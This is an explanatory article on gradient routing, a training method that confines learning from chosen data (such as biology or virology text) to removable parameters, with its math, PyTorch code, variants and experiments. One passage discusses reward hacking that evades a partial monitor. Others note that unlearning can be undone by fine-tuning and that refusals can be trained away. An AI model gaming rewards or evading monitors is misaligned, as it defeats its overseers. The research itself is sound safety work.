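# Gradient routing: controlling which parts of a neural network learn from which data

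## What problem gradient routing addresses

Gradient routing trains a neural network so that chosen data change only chosen parts of it. The aim is to put a piece of knowledge or a behavioural tendency in a part of the network that the developer knows in advance. The developer can then delete that part after training, switch it off for some users, or monitor its activity.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter language model on English Wikipedia and tried to keep biology knowledge out of the finished model while leaving the biology articles in the training set. In every block of the network, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. When the model trained on an article that Wikipedia's topic classifier had labelled as biology, only the reserved parts changed. At the end of training, they set those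 parts to zero. The resulting model predicted biology text worse than a comparison model that had never trained on the labelled articles. On history, geography and culture, it did worse than an ordinary model by about as much as if training had been cut by 5%.

Researchers in this field call the material they want to isolate, here biology, the forget data, and everything else the retain data. The parts of the network reserved for the forget data are the forget parameters, and the rest are the retain parameters.

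### The parts of a network and how training changes them

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed afterward. Its activations are the numbers it computes from each input to make a prediction.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of blocks, each of which reads the vector and adds to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. Each block contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward layer), which works on each token position separately and consists of many neurons. Neuron *i* computes an activation aᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x) from the incoming vector x, where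 wᵢ holds its input weights and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. It then adds aᵢvᵢ to the residual stream, where vᵢ holds its output weights. Setting a neuron's weights to zero, which researchers call ablation, therefore removes its whole contribution without changing the weights of other neurons.

In each training step, the network first makes a prediction in the forward pass, and the loss L measures how bad that prediction was. For a language model, L is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the backward pass, backpropagation works back from the loss through the network to compute the gradient ∂L/∂θ for each parameter θ, which is how much the loss would change per small change in θ. The optimiser then moves each parameter a small step against its gradient, in the simplest case θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ, where η is the learning rate. In ordinary training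 every example can change every parameter, so knowledge from any one source spreads through the network without anyone choosing where it goes. Gradient routing changes the backward pass, mostly by setting some gradients to zero for some examples.

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Some of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers or actions and learns from a reward instead of the correct next token.

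### Supervising outputs and leaving the inside alone

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) observe that this training cycle uses only a network's inputs and outputs. Two networks with the same loss can arrive at their answers differently, and the training signal does not distinguish between them. Yet a network's inner workings determine several properties that Cloud and colleagues consider important for safety, including transparency, the absence of sensitive information or harmful capabilities, and whether the system's goals carry over reliably to situations outside its training.

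One response is to reverse-engineer trained networks until people understand them fully. Cloud and colleagues think this is more than is necessary. They argue that controlling the mechanisms behind a few safety-critical properties might already support significant guarantees. They call this approach mechanistic supervision, which means using data to influence particular parts of a network's interior. Their argument depends on the uncertain assumption that a dangerous capability can occupy a separate part of the network. They acknowledge that capabilities are often entangled. For example, much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is general biology.

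In *Gradient Routing*, a talk on work he had supervised, Turner (2024) gave another reason to intervene on a model's internals. If a developer penalises a model for showing an ability on a particular set of examples, the model can avoid the penalty by not showing the ability on those examples, while still having it. His group took a different approach: "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens."

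Researchers have proposed three main uses for this control. The most direct is to remove a capability that nobody should have, as in the Wikipedia case.

Another problem is access control. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out that the knowledge for making vaccines overlaps with the knowledge for making biological weapons, so a developer who must give every user the same model can only provide that knowledge to everyone or withhold it from everyone. They borrow the principle of least privilege from computer security, which gives each user only the permissions their task requires. With each sensitive capability in its own module, a vaccine laboratory could use the virology module while the public version runs without it.

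Gradient routing may also help when the developer can detect only some instances of a behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward in ways its designers did not intend. A monitor, a classifier that reads the model's output, catches some hacks and systematically misses others. If the developer subtracts reward whenever the monitor flags an output, training favours the hacks it misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues instead leave the reward unchanged and use the flag only to decide which parameters an example may update.

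### What the existing tools do, and where they fall short

The obvious alternative for removal is data filtering, which takes the forget data out of the training set before training. It works well because a model that was never trained on the material has little to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. The models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards they were compared with.

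However, filtering depends on labels, and at the scale of pretraining these come from automatic methods that take little compute. For example, *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, filters out hazardous biology using a blocklist of 6,178 terms, which flags any document containing two or more of them. On the test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the target documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it caught were targets (its precision), so more than half were harmless. Used alone, it removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Shilov and colleagues use these figures as an example but attribute them to a classifier. The trained classifier in *Deep Ignorance* is a second stage that rechecks what the blocklist flags. In the final phase of training, where O'Brien and colleagues tried both versions, adding the classifier reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

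Forget data that the labels miss are probably a stronger objection to filtering than wasted data, since O'Brien and colleagues saw no clear loss on general benchmarks even with the cruder filter. Harmful passages sit inside ordinary documents, and the model trains as normal on any that the filter misses. A developer can lower the threshold to catch more of them, but this also throws away more useful material. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it. Gradient routing will not fix this problem, and Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to share it.

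Post-hoc unlearning takes the opposite route and tries to suppress knowledge in a model that already has it. The usual method for comparison is RMU, representation misdirection for unlearning, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced. RMU fine-tunes the finished model on an objective with two terms, which *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes. In symbols the loss is roughly

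L = E_forget ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the model's activation vector at a chosen layer for input x, and h₀(x) is the same vector in a frozen copy of the original model. The vector u points in a fixed random direction, c sets its length, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pushes the activations for forget data towards a meaningless target, while the second keeps the activations for retain data near their original values.

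This takes little compute, and the model stops answering direct questions. But the knowledge seems largely to remain in the weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found that retraining after RMU brought accuracy back close to its original level. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), even fine-tuning on harmless text can restore what an unlearned model had apparently lost.

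Refusal training and output classifiers are even more superficial. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, and an output classifier is a second model that screens what the first one writes. Roland and colleagues stress that both leave the capability in place, so a user who finds the right prompt can still use it. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the classifier or fine-tune it to stop refusing.

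Another option for access control is to train a separate model on filtered data for each group of users. Roland and colleagues consider this the gold standard but too expensive, because each combination of capabilities requires its own training run and its own model to keep in service.

### Earlier ways of giving a network separate parts

Researchers wanted to build networks from parts with known jobs long before gradient routing. In a modular network, a routing function decides which modules process a given input. The network usually learns this function itself, and the developer learns what each module does only afterwards, if at all. Cloud and colleagues cite a smaller line of work, going back to 1992, in which metadata such as the language of a text or the type of task determines which modules are used.

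Among methods for language models, DEMix (domain expert mixture) is the closest to gradient routing. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced every MLP layer in a transformer with eight parallel MLPs, called experts, one for each source of training text, such as court opinions, medical papers or Reddit comments. During training, only the expert matching a document's label processes the document's tokens, while all documents share the attention layers. After training, a developer can remove an expert, and the remaining model approximates one never trained on that source.

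This separation has two drawbacks. The legal expert does not process medical papers, so each expert must separately learn whatever the two fields have in common, and from less text. Mislabelled documents cause a worse problem. A medical paper with the wrong label trains the wrong expert, and what the medical expert has already learned cannot reduce the prediction error because that expert is not running.

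Adapters are small modules that a developer adds to a pretrained model and trains while the original weights stay frozen. The best-known version, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds a compact correction to existing weight matrices. Shilov and colleagues compare their masking to LoRA because in both cases the whole network computes the prediction while only a small part of it learns. But adapters are added after pretraining, so if the base model has already learned virology from its pretraining text, removing a virology adapter does not remove that knowledge. Roland and colleagues add that adapters may be too small to absorb a capability at the scale of pretraining.

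### What gradient routing changes

With adapters, a trained network learns in only some of its parameters but computes with all of them. Gradient routing makes this possible while a network is still learning everything. Cloud and colleagues write that it "decouples the localization of *learning* from the localization of *computation*." For example, a biology article and a history article can update different neurons, and both sets of neurons can still help predict both articles. The method also leaves the loss or reward unchanged, so labeling errors put some learning in the wrong part of the network but don't change what the model is rewarded for.

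Cloud and colleagues claim that forget data without a label should also be learned mostly in the forget parameters, because the forward pass is shared and the useful features in those parameters are already active. They call this absorption, and it is the method's most distinctive claim. But sharing the forward pass also means that the retain parameters have always worked alongside the forget parameters and may work badly without them, so later versions of the method switch off the forget parameters for part of training.

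### Who developed it

Alex Cloud, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, Evžen Wybitul and Joseph Miller developed gradient routing under Alex Turner in 2024 at MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a research training programme. MATS, the funding platform Manifund and the Long Term Future Fund paid for the work. The researchers' largest model had 0.7 billion parameters.

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues, working through Anthropic's fellowship programme, published a revised masking rule called SGTM (Selective GradienT Masking). The team included Cloud, by then at Anthropic, and Goldman-Wetzler. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, published GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), the version for access control, and trained models of up to 5 billion parameters. In October 2026, Ward and colleagues published GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), which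 applied the method to reinforcement learning on language models of up to 8 billion parameters, and to a 32-billion-parameter model that learned from another model's recorded outputs. That team came mainly from MATS and again included Turner, now at the research organisation FAR AI.

Cloud is an author of all four of these papers, and most of the evidence on gradient routing comes from him and his collaborators. Other groups have tried related ideas, for instance to confine memorised text.

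## How masking a gradient decides where learning happens

Gradient routing works on the backward pass, so its definition starts from the chain rule.

### The routed derivative

Backpropagation treats a network as a graph. Each node is a quantity in the calculation: a parameter, an activation or the loss L. An arrow runs from node n to node c when the network uses n directly to compute c, and c is then called a child of n. A small change in n reaches the loss through all of n's children, so the chain rule adds up their contributions:

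∂L/∂n = Σ_c (∂L/∂c) · (∂c/∂n)

The sum runs over the children c of n, and ∂c/∂n is the rate at which c changes with n. The calculation starts at the loss, where ∂L/∂L = 1, and works back to the parameters.

Cloud and colleagues add one factor to each term. For every training example zᵢ and every arrow from n to c, the user chooses a number αⁱ(n,c). The routed derivative, written here as Dᵢ(n), is then

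Dᵢ(L) = 1

Dᵢ(n) = Σ_c αⁱ(n,c) · Dᵢ(c) · (∂c/∂n)

Here ∂c/∂n is evaluated at the example zᵢ. All the α values for one example make up its gradient route. After the backward pass, the optimiser receives the routed parameter derivatives, combined over the batch, instead of the ordinary ones.

If every α equals 1, the second line is the chain rule, so ordinary backpropagation is a special case of gradient routing. The ordinary and routed calculations both start from 1 at the loss, so they agree at the nodes that feed directly into the loss, then at the nodes before those, and so on back to the parameters. If an arrow's α is 0 for an example, the arrow still carries its value forward but carries no gradient back. Freezing a layer, which is common in fine-tuning, means giving the same parameters a 0 for every example.

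The derivative of the loss with respect to n is a sum over the paths from n to the loss. Each path contributes the product of the local derivatives along it, and gradient routing multiplies that product by the α values on the path. Setting α to zero on one arrow removes every path that uses that arrow and leaves the other paths unchanged. A mask therefore protects a weight completely only if it blocks every path from that weight to the loss.

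Multiplying gradients by a mask is older than gradient routing. Cloud and colleagues list several precedents, including meProp, a 2017 method that keeps only the largest entries of each gradient. In gradient routing, the mask instead depends on what the example is about.

Storing a separate α for every arrow and every example would take a lot of memory. Cloud and colleagues avoid this by masking only a few layers and using the same α values for all examples in a group, such as the forget data. Masking then adds one multiplication per masked entry, which is negligible next to the network's matrix multiplications.

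### The stop-gradient code

The 2024 implementation uses PyTorch, a standard software library for training neural networks. It loops over the layers and does two things at each one:

```
act = layer(x)
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

The first line computes the layer's output. In the second, `detach()` is the stop-gradient operator, which returns the same numbers as `act` but makes backpropagation treat them as constants. The mask holds one α value for each output entry that the user wants to control.

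In the forward pass, the two terms add up to mask · act + (1 − mask) · act, which equals act for any value of the mask. If act is 3, a mask of 0 gives 0 + 3, and a mask of 0.5 gives 1.5 + 1.5. The next layer therefore receives what it would have received without the mask, so the loss is the same.

In the backward pass, the second term is a constant, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. The derivative of the new x with respect to act is the mask, so backpropagation multiplies the gradient from later layers by the mask before passing it to earlier ones. Masking cannot change the prediction on the current example, but it can change predictions in later training steps because it changes how the weights update.

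### A network with two units

This code masks the gradient where it passes back through an activation, which is called activation-gradient masking. A very small network shows what it protects and what it leaves open. Let the output be

y = v₁w₁x + v₂w₂x

Suppose a network has two units. Unit 1 computes h₁ = w₁x from the input x and adds v₁h₁ to the output y, and unit 2 does the same with its own weights, w₂ and v₂. Unit 2 is the forget region, which the developer will delete after training. The network is training on a forget example with x = 1 and a target of 2. The weights are w₁ = w₂ = 1 and v₁ = v₂ = 0.5, so y = 1. The loss is ½(y − 2)² and the step size is 0.1.

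The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is y − 2 = −1. The ordinary gradients for unit 1 are

∂L/∂v₁ = (y − 2) · h₁ = −1

∂L/∂w₁ = (y − 2) · v₁ · x = −0.5

Unit 2 has the same gradients, so ordinary training raises both output weights from 0.5 to 0.6 and both input weights from 1 to 1.05.

Activation-gradient masking zeroes the gradient flowing back through h₁. The weight w₁ affects the loss only through h₁, so it stays at 1. But v₁ acts on h₁ after the unit computes it, so the gradient for v₁ does not pass through the mask. That gradient is still −1, and v₁ still rises to 0.6.

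In parameter-gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues use, the backward pass runs without a mask and produces all four gradients. The training code then sets the gradients of w₁ and v₁ to zero before the optimiser updates the parameters, so neither weight changes.

| | w₁ | v₁ | w₂ | v₂ | Output | Output without unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
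| Ordinary training | 1.05 | 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.6 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| Activation-gradient masking | 1 | 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.6 | 1.23 | 0.6 |
| Parameter-gradient masking | 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.6 | 1.13 | 0.5 |

The last column shows how well removal works. With parameter-gradient masking, deleting unit 2 returns the output to 0.5, as if the model had never trained on the forget example. With activation-gradient masking, the output after deletion is 0.6. Ordinary training would have left it at 0.63, so in this example the mask prevented less than a quarter of the change. That proportion depends on the numbers chosen, but activation-gradient masking leaves the path open regardless.

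Parameter-gradient masking also has a drawback. The column for the full output shows that the network learned less from the example, because two of its four weights did not change.

Both kinds of masking fit the definition of the routed derivative. Parameters are nodes with nothing before them in the graph, so a zero on the arrows that leave a parameter stops that parameter from learning and affects nothing else. This amounts to choosing a separate learning rate for each parameter and each data point, a special case that Cloud and colleagues describe in an appendix. In their experiments, they mask activations instead.

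### Where forget data gets through in a transformer

In a transformer's MLP, w₁ corresponds to the first weight matrix, W₁, which holds the neurons' input weights, and v₁ corresponds to the second, W₂, which holds their output weights. W₂ is called the down-projection because it maps the neurons back to the smaller residual stream. A mask on the neurons' activations protects their input weights in W₁, but not W₂ or the bias b₂ that the layer adds to its output.

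Attention has the same gap. Each head computes its result from its own query, key and value matrices. An output matrix W_O and a bias b_O then write the results into the residual stream. According to Shilov and colleagues, activation-gradient masking lets forget data update weights in W₂, b₂, W_O and b_O that survive ablation. They also point out that the 2024 method masks only some layers, so the other layers learn from forget data as usual.

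Joint parameters are weights that both kinds of data update and that remain after ablation. SGTM is designed to avoid them, but the small set of parameters in the normalisation layers stays joint. In each block, the forget parameters are the query, key and value matrices of the forget heads, the part of W_O that reads from those heads, and the input weights, input biases and output weights of the forget neurons. The block's remaining parameters are retain parameters, including all of b₂ and b_O, which do not belong to any one neuron or head. The token embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, are also retain parameters by default.

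When Shilov and colleagues reopened only the down-projections within SGTM, the network learned the retain data somewhat better, but the trade-off between keeping retain knowledge and removing forget knowledge got worse. This result supports their explanation more directly than a comparison between SGTM and the 2024 method, because those two methods differ in several ways.

### What happens to earlier layers

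The second problem with activation-gradient masking needs at least one more layer to show up. Suppose that x in the example is not fixed but comes from an earlier weight u, with x = u · s and s = u = 1. The weight u affects the output through both units, so its ordinary gradient is

∂L/∂u = (y − 2) · (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂) · s = −1 · (0.5 + 0.5) = −1

Blocking the gradient at h₁ removes the first term in the bracket and leaves −0.5. The forward pass still uses both units, but the gradient for u now accounts for only one of them. Here it has the right sign but half the right size. With other weights, it can have the wrong sign. If v₁w₁ were 1 and v₂w₂ were −0.5, the full bracket would be 0.5 and the masked one −0.5, so any error at the output would move u in the direction that makes the prediction worse.

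This matters even when u is a weight that the forget data should train. A forget neuron in an early block affects the prediction partly through retain neurons in later blocks. If masks cut the gradient at those later neurons, the early neuron's gradient omits that part of its effect. The residual stream reduces this error because it carries some gradient past each block without going through the masked neurons. Parameter-gradient masking avoids the error because the backward pass computes every gradient correctly before the code discards some of them.

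Masking activation gradients has the practical advantage that one batch can use many different masks, because a layer's output has a separate entry for each token of each example. A weight's gradient has normally been summed over the whole batch before the training code can access it. If the batch mixes forget and retain examples, setting that gradient to zero discards the retain data's contribution too. The simplest solution is to use batches that contain only one kind of data, as Roland and colleagues do in GRAM. Otherwise, the code has to compute the two groups' gradients separately and add them afterwards.

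### Running retain data without the forget parameters

Masking gradients does not train the retain parameters to work alone. At its starting weights, the two-unit network outputs 1 on a retain example with x = 1 and a target of 1, so the loss is zero and no weights change. But after the developer deletes unit 2, the output is 0.5. Training never corrected this error because the error never occurred while both units were running.

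Forward-pass masking deals with this by setting the forget parameters to zero while the network processes retain data. With unit 2 off, the output for the retain example is 0.5 and the error is −0.5. The step raises v₁ to 0.55 and w₁ to 1.025, which raises the output of unit 1 alone to about 0.56. Repeated steps bring that output towards the target.

During a training step on retain data, SGTM sets the forget parameters to zero, which keeps that data from changing them. A neuron whose input and output weights are all zero has zero activation and passes no gradient back, so the gradients of its weights are zero. After the step, SGTM restores the forget parameters to their previous values.

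SGTM treats three groups of data differently. For labelled forget data, the whole network runs but only the forget parameters learn. For data in the retain group, only the retain parameters run and learn. Everything else, including whatever the labels miss, trains the whole network without any mask. Shilov and colleagues intend the retain group for examples with reliable labels, and it can be small. In the Wikipedia run, they used a random 10% of the non-biology articles.

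Putting all the supposed retain data in this group is risky because some of it may be mislabeled. If a biology article ends up there by mistake, the forget parameters are off when the network processes it, so only the retain parameters can learn from it and absorption cannot happen. The mistake does less harm in the unmasked group, where the forget parameters take part in the prediction.

Masking the forward pass goes beyond the 2024 definition, which concerns only the backward pass. In their unlearning experiments, Cloud and colleagues instead repaired the network after ablation by briefly fine-tuning it on retain data. GRAM and GRAFT do mask the forward pass. GRAM switches off modules that do not belong to the current data, and GRAFT trains partly with the forget adapter off.

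Shilov and colleagues also tested the reverse arrangement, in which the retain parameters are turned off while the network processes forget data. This protects most retain weights, but it changes the prediction, the loss and all the remaining gradients, because only a few neurons and heads are left to model biology text.

### Choosing what to route and where

The definition allows any α for any arrow and any example. Cloud and colleagues compare choosing these values to choosing a network architecture, where developers use intuition to find candidates and small experiments to decide between them. They advise checking whether the target region is large enough for the data routed to it. They also advise checking whether the intended split goes against what the network would naturally learn, in which case it may need strong regularisation, an added penalty that discourages unwanted solutions.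 If the developer plans to delete the region, training should also prepare the rest of the network to work without it.

Labels can apply to single tokens, documents or whole attempts at a task. In their virology experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, including those for *virus*, *RNA* and *antibodies*. A word list like this takes very little effort, but it ignores context. The list also contains *cell*, for example, so the method would also route that word in an article about prisons.

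Token masks are also less exact than they appear, because each prediction depends, through the attention heads, on activations at earlier positions in the text. A mask at the position where the network predicts *virus* doesn't block the gradients that flow back through the words before it. Cloud and colleagues call their token-by-token strategy naive but found it surprisingly effective. They think some problems may need routes that depend on the entire sequence.

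SGTM labels whole documents, which avoids this gap because every token in a document gets the same treatment. But the retain parameters then learn nothing from the ordinary language in a biology article. In reinforcement learning, Ward and colleagues label whole trajectories, each the record of one attempt by the model at a task. This works because, once the training code has scored each attempt against the others in its group, the loss is a sum of separate terms, one per trajectory.

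To hold what an eight-layer network learned from the routed data, Cloud and colleagues added 64 new neurons to each of the first five layers. For virology, they reserved 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 20-layer network. They chose MLP neurons because earlier research had found evidence that transformers store facts there, and because when they reserved attention heads instead, ablating them greatly reduced performance on the data the model was meant to retain. SGTM reserves both neurons and heads in every block. In the Wikipedia model, the reserved share of each was smaller than the 3.7% of tokens that came from biology articles.

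A larger region can hold more of the knowledge meant to be forgotten, but it may also take in knowledge needed for the retain data, in which case deleting the region does more harm. The developer cannot see this trade-off until after training.

Most masks in the 2024 paper are binary, where 1 lets the gradient through and 0 blocks it. The experiment on children's stories used finer values because its forget data, stories about trees and forests, still consist mostly of common words. Cloud and colleagues set the mask for each token by how much more often it appeared in forget stories than in the others. *Tree* appeared only in forget stories and got the full mask. *Bird* appeared about 73 times per 10,000 tokens in forget stories and 19 times elsewhere, so it got a partial mask. The gradient for *the* passed unchanged.

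The full mask in that experiment was −0.75 rather than 0. A negative value reverses the gradient, so training changes the input weights of the original neurons to make the routed token less likely. For *bird*, mixing the full mask with ordinary training gave a mask value of about 0.27, so about a quarter of the gradient still went through.

A negative mask reverses the gradient, which can partly offset the leak through the output weights but does not stop it. In the two-unit network, a mask of −0.75 at h₁ lowers the input weight w₁ from 1 to 0.9625, but v₁ still rises to 0.6. Without unit 2, the output is then 0.58, which is better than the 0.6 that a mask of 0 gives but still above 0.5.

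Cloud and colleagues note that a negative mask could lead the new neurons to raise the probability of the routed words while the original neurons lower it. Deleting the new neurons would then leave a network that suppresses those words but may still know the subject. Their preliminary measurements are evidence against this. Compared with networks trained only on retain stories, the ablated networks had, on average, a higher loss on the unrouted forget-story tokens and a lower loss on the routed ones. Suppression of the routed words alone would have produced the opposite pattern. The virology experiment used a mask of −0.00000005, which is effectively zero.

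Mask values can also exceed 1. When the monitor flags a trajectory, GRAFT gives the retain adapter a weight of 0 and the forget adapter a weight of 2. Ward and colleagues reason that if one of two equally large adapters stops learning from an example, the total push towards the behaviour halves. Training would then reinforce flagged behaviour less than unflagged behaviour, so the monitor would act as a reward signal after all. Doubling the other adapter's gradient restores the total.

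Cloud and colleagues report that results are sensitive to all three choices, which makes it hard to balance removal against retain performance.

### Why Adam complicates masking

So far, each weight has moved by its gradient times a fixed step size. In that case a gradient of zero means that the weight stays still, and doubling a gradient doubles the step. Adam, the optimiser that nearly all language models use in some version, breaks both rules. For each weight θ with gradient g, it keeps two running averages:

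m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η · m / (√s + ε)

Here m is an average of recent gradients and s is an average of their squares. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (This leaves out a correction for the first steps of training.) Cloud and colleagues write that gradient routing works with any gradient-based optimiser, including Adam. Adam can run on masked gradients, but its updates can differ from what the mask specifies.

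If the mask sets g to zero, m shrinks but does not become zero, so the weight keeps moving in the direction set by its earlier gradients. Shilov and colleagues use β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. With these values, a weight that had been receiving a steady gradient would move the equivalent of about twelve more full steps after its gradient stopped permanently. AdamW, the variant they use, also has weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step whether or not it has a gradient. At the highest learning rate in the Wikipedia run, the decay shrinks a weight by about 6% over 100 steps.

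None of this by itself carries forget data into the retain parameters, because the mask removes those gradients before they enter the optimizer's running averages. But weights that the developer believes are frozen still move. The problem is worse for a forget region devoted to a rare subject, which may go many steps without a gradient while weight decay shrinks the weights that store what it has learned. It matters less for the token masks of the 2024 paper, because nearly every batch also contains retain data, which gives the original neurons a gradient.

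GRAM's remedy is to give each set of parameters its own AdamW optimiser, an arrangement that Roland and colleagues credit to Shilov and colleagues. The training code can then skip the optimiser step for a protected set, which leaves its weights and running averages unchanged and applies no weight decay until its next update. Separate optimisers would make no difference if they all took a step on every batch, because Adam already keeps separate averages for each weight.

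Skipping steps does not help when each batch contains both flagged and unflagged data, as in GRAFT. The retain adapter should then take a smaller step instead of skipping it, but Adam's division by √s counteracts the reduction. If a mask halves all the gradients of a weight, m and √s both halve, so their ratio is unchanged and the weight moves as far as before.

Suppose the monitor flags half the trajectories in every batch, and each adapter would receive a gradient of 1 without routing. GRAFT multiplies the flagged half's contribution by 0 for the retain adapter and by 2 for the forget adapter, so the retain adapter receives 0.5 and the forget adapter receives 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Ordinary Adam divides each adapter's average gradient by that gradient's typical size, so both adapters take a step of size 1 and the intended difference in scale disappears. The mask still determines which trajectories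 influence the direction of each step.

Ward and colleagues solve this by computing the average m from the routed gradient, with the weights 0 and 2, and the average s from the unrouted gradient. The unrouted gradient is what the adapter would have received if both weights were 1. In the example, √s is 1 for both adapters, and the retain adapter takes a step of 0.5 while the forget adapter takes a step of 1.5.

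## Placing features in chosen parts of a representation

Developers can also use gradient routing to arrange a network's internal representation without deleting anything. They choose before training which numbers inside the network will represent which information, so they do not have to search for that information afterwards. Cloud and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, photographs and web text.

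### Splitting the encoding of handwritten digits

An autoencoder is a network in which an encoder compresses the input into a short list of numbers, called the encoding, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the input from the encoding alone. Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a 32-number encoding on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images of 28 × 28 pixels. They wanted one half of the encoding to represent only the digits 0–4 and the other half only 5–9, while a single decoder could still rebuild all ten digits from the whole encoding.

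Training an autoencoder on only some digits does not keep information about the others out of its encoding. An ordinary autoencoder trained on 5–9 alone still encoded enough information to reconstruct 0–4, with the same average error per pixel (0.08) as for the digits it had trained on. Handwritten digits share many strokes, so an encoding that records the curves of an 8 also records most of a 3.

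The routing masks sit at the encoder's output. For an image of a 3, the gradient of the reconstruction error passes back only through the first 16 numbers, and for an 8 only through the last 16. The forward pass uses all 32 numbers for every image, and the decoder and the earlier encoder layers learn from all ten digits. The full loss is

L = L_reconstruction + 0.003 · L_L1 + 0.1 · L_correlation

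The L1 term is the sum of the absolute values of the 32 numbers, averaged over the batch, and it pushes the numbers towards zero. The last term penalises correlations between the two halves.

To find out what each half of the encoding contained, Cloud and colleagues trained two extra decoders, which they call certificates. Each certificate is trained to reconstruct all ten digits from only one half. If the main decoder can reconstruct a digit and a certificate cannot, the information is probably missing from that certificate's half. Training a certificate does not change the encoder, so the encoder cannot adapt to this test. A different decoder might still recover traces that a certificate misses.

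Over 20 runs, the certificate for the 5–9 half had an average error of 0.08 on 5–9 and 0.32 on 0–4. It produced nearly the same image for any digit from 0–4. The other certificate showed the reverse pattern. The results varied little between runs, with 90% of the errors on 0–4 falling between 0.31 and 0.33.

### How much of the split comes from the penalties

Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the method removed. These are the errors of the certificate for the 5–9 half, where a successful split means a high error on 0–4 and a low one on 5–9:

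| Training of the autoencoder | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing with both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Same, with a separate decoder for each set of digits | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Routing without the correlation penalty | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Routing without either penalty | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Same, with a separate decoder for each set of digits | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Routing 5–9 only, with a stronger L1 penalty on the tested half | 0.23 | 0.13 |
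| No routing, both penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| No routing, trained on 5–9 only, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| No routing, trained on 5–9 only, L1 penalty of 0.001 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

Neither routing without penalties nor penalties without routing split the encoding. With routing alone, the certificate could rebuild every digit when the decoders were separate but none when there was one shared decoder. Cloud and colleagues do not explain the result with the shared decoder.

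The L1 penalty probably matters because the masks apply only to the reconstruction error. When the network trains on a 3, the 5–9 half gets a gradient only from the penalty, which pushes its numbers towards zero. When the network trains on an 8, that half also gets a gradient from the reconstruction error, which opposes the penalty. Without the penalty, nothing discourages features learned from an 8 from also responding to a 3.

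The last row of the table shows that an L1 penalty and selected data can produce much of the same separation without masks. But that autoencoder trains on only half the digits, while routing produces one network that handles all ten. Routing also worked, though less cleanly, in a harder version where 0–4 could train both halves and only the gradient from 5–9 was restricted. This required raising the L1 penalty on the 5–9 half from 0.003 to 0.02.

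The clean result depends on the set-up. Cloud and colleagues call separating the digits "unnatural" for an autoencoder and say it needs heavy regularisation. Across a wide range of settings, and for most other ways of dividing the digits, the certificates still had higher error on digits outside their half, but the reconstructed images looked less clearly different. Cloud and colleagues also report splitting the encoding into ten parts, one per digit, but give no figures for that test.

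### Photographs in a deeper network

The second image experiment used CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes such as *otter*, *castle* and *train*. Cloud and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet, a common type of image network, to name the class of each photograph. They treated the convolutional layers as the encoder and the short final stage as the decoder. They routed the first 50 classes to half of the encoder's output channels and the other 50 to the other half. Each certificate was a copy of the final stage that received only half the channels.

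Over four runs, routing with an L1 penalty strongly separated the two groups of classes, but the full classifier became significantly less accurate than an ordinary one. Brief follow-up tests suggested that routing caused both the separation and the loss of accuracy, and that the penalty only sharpened the separation. Cloud and colleagues call this consistent with the MNIST results, but routing without a penalty did not produce a separation on MNIST. The difference may arise because a classifier can discard everything about a photograph except its class, while an autoencoder has to keep the strokes that different digits share.

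They also split the representation in the middle of the network. This worked only after they added a convolutional layer at the start of each decoder to break the residual connection, the shortcut that carries a layer's input around that layer.

### One dimension for California

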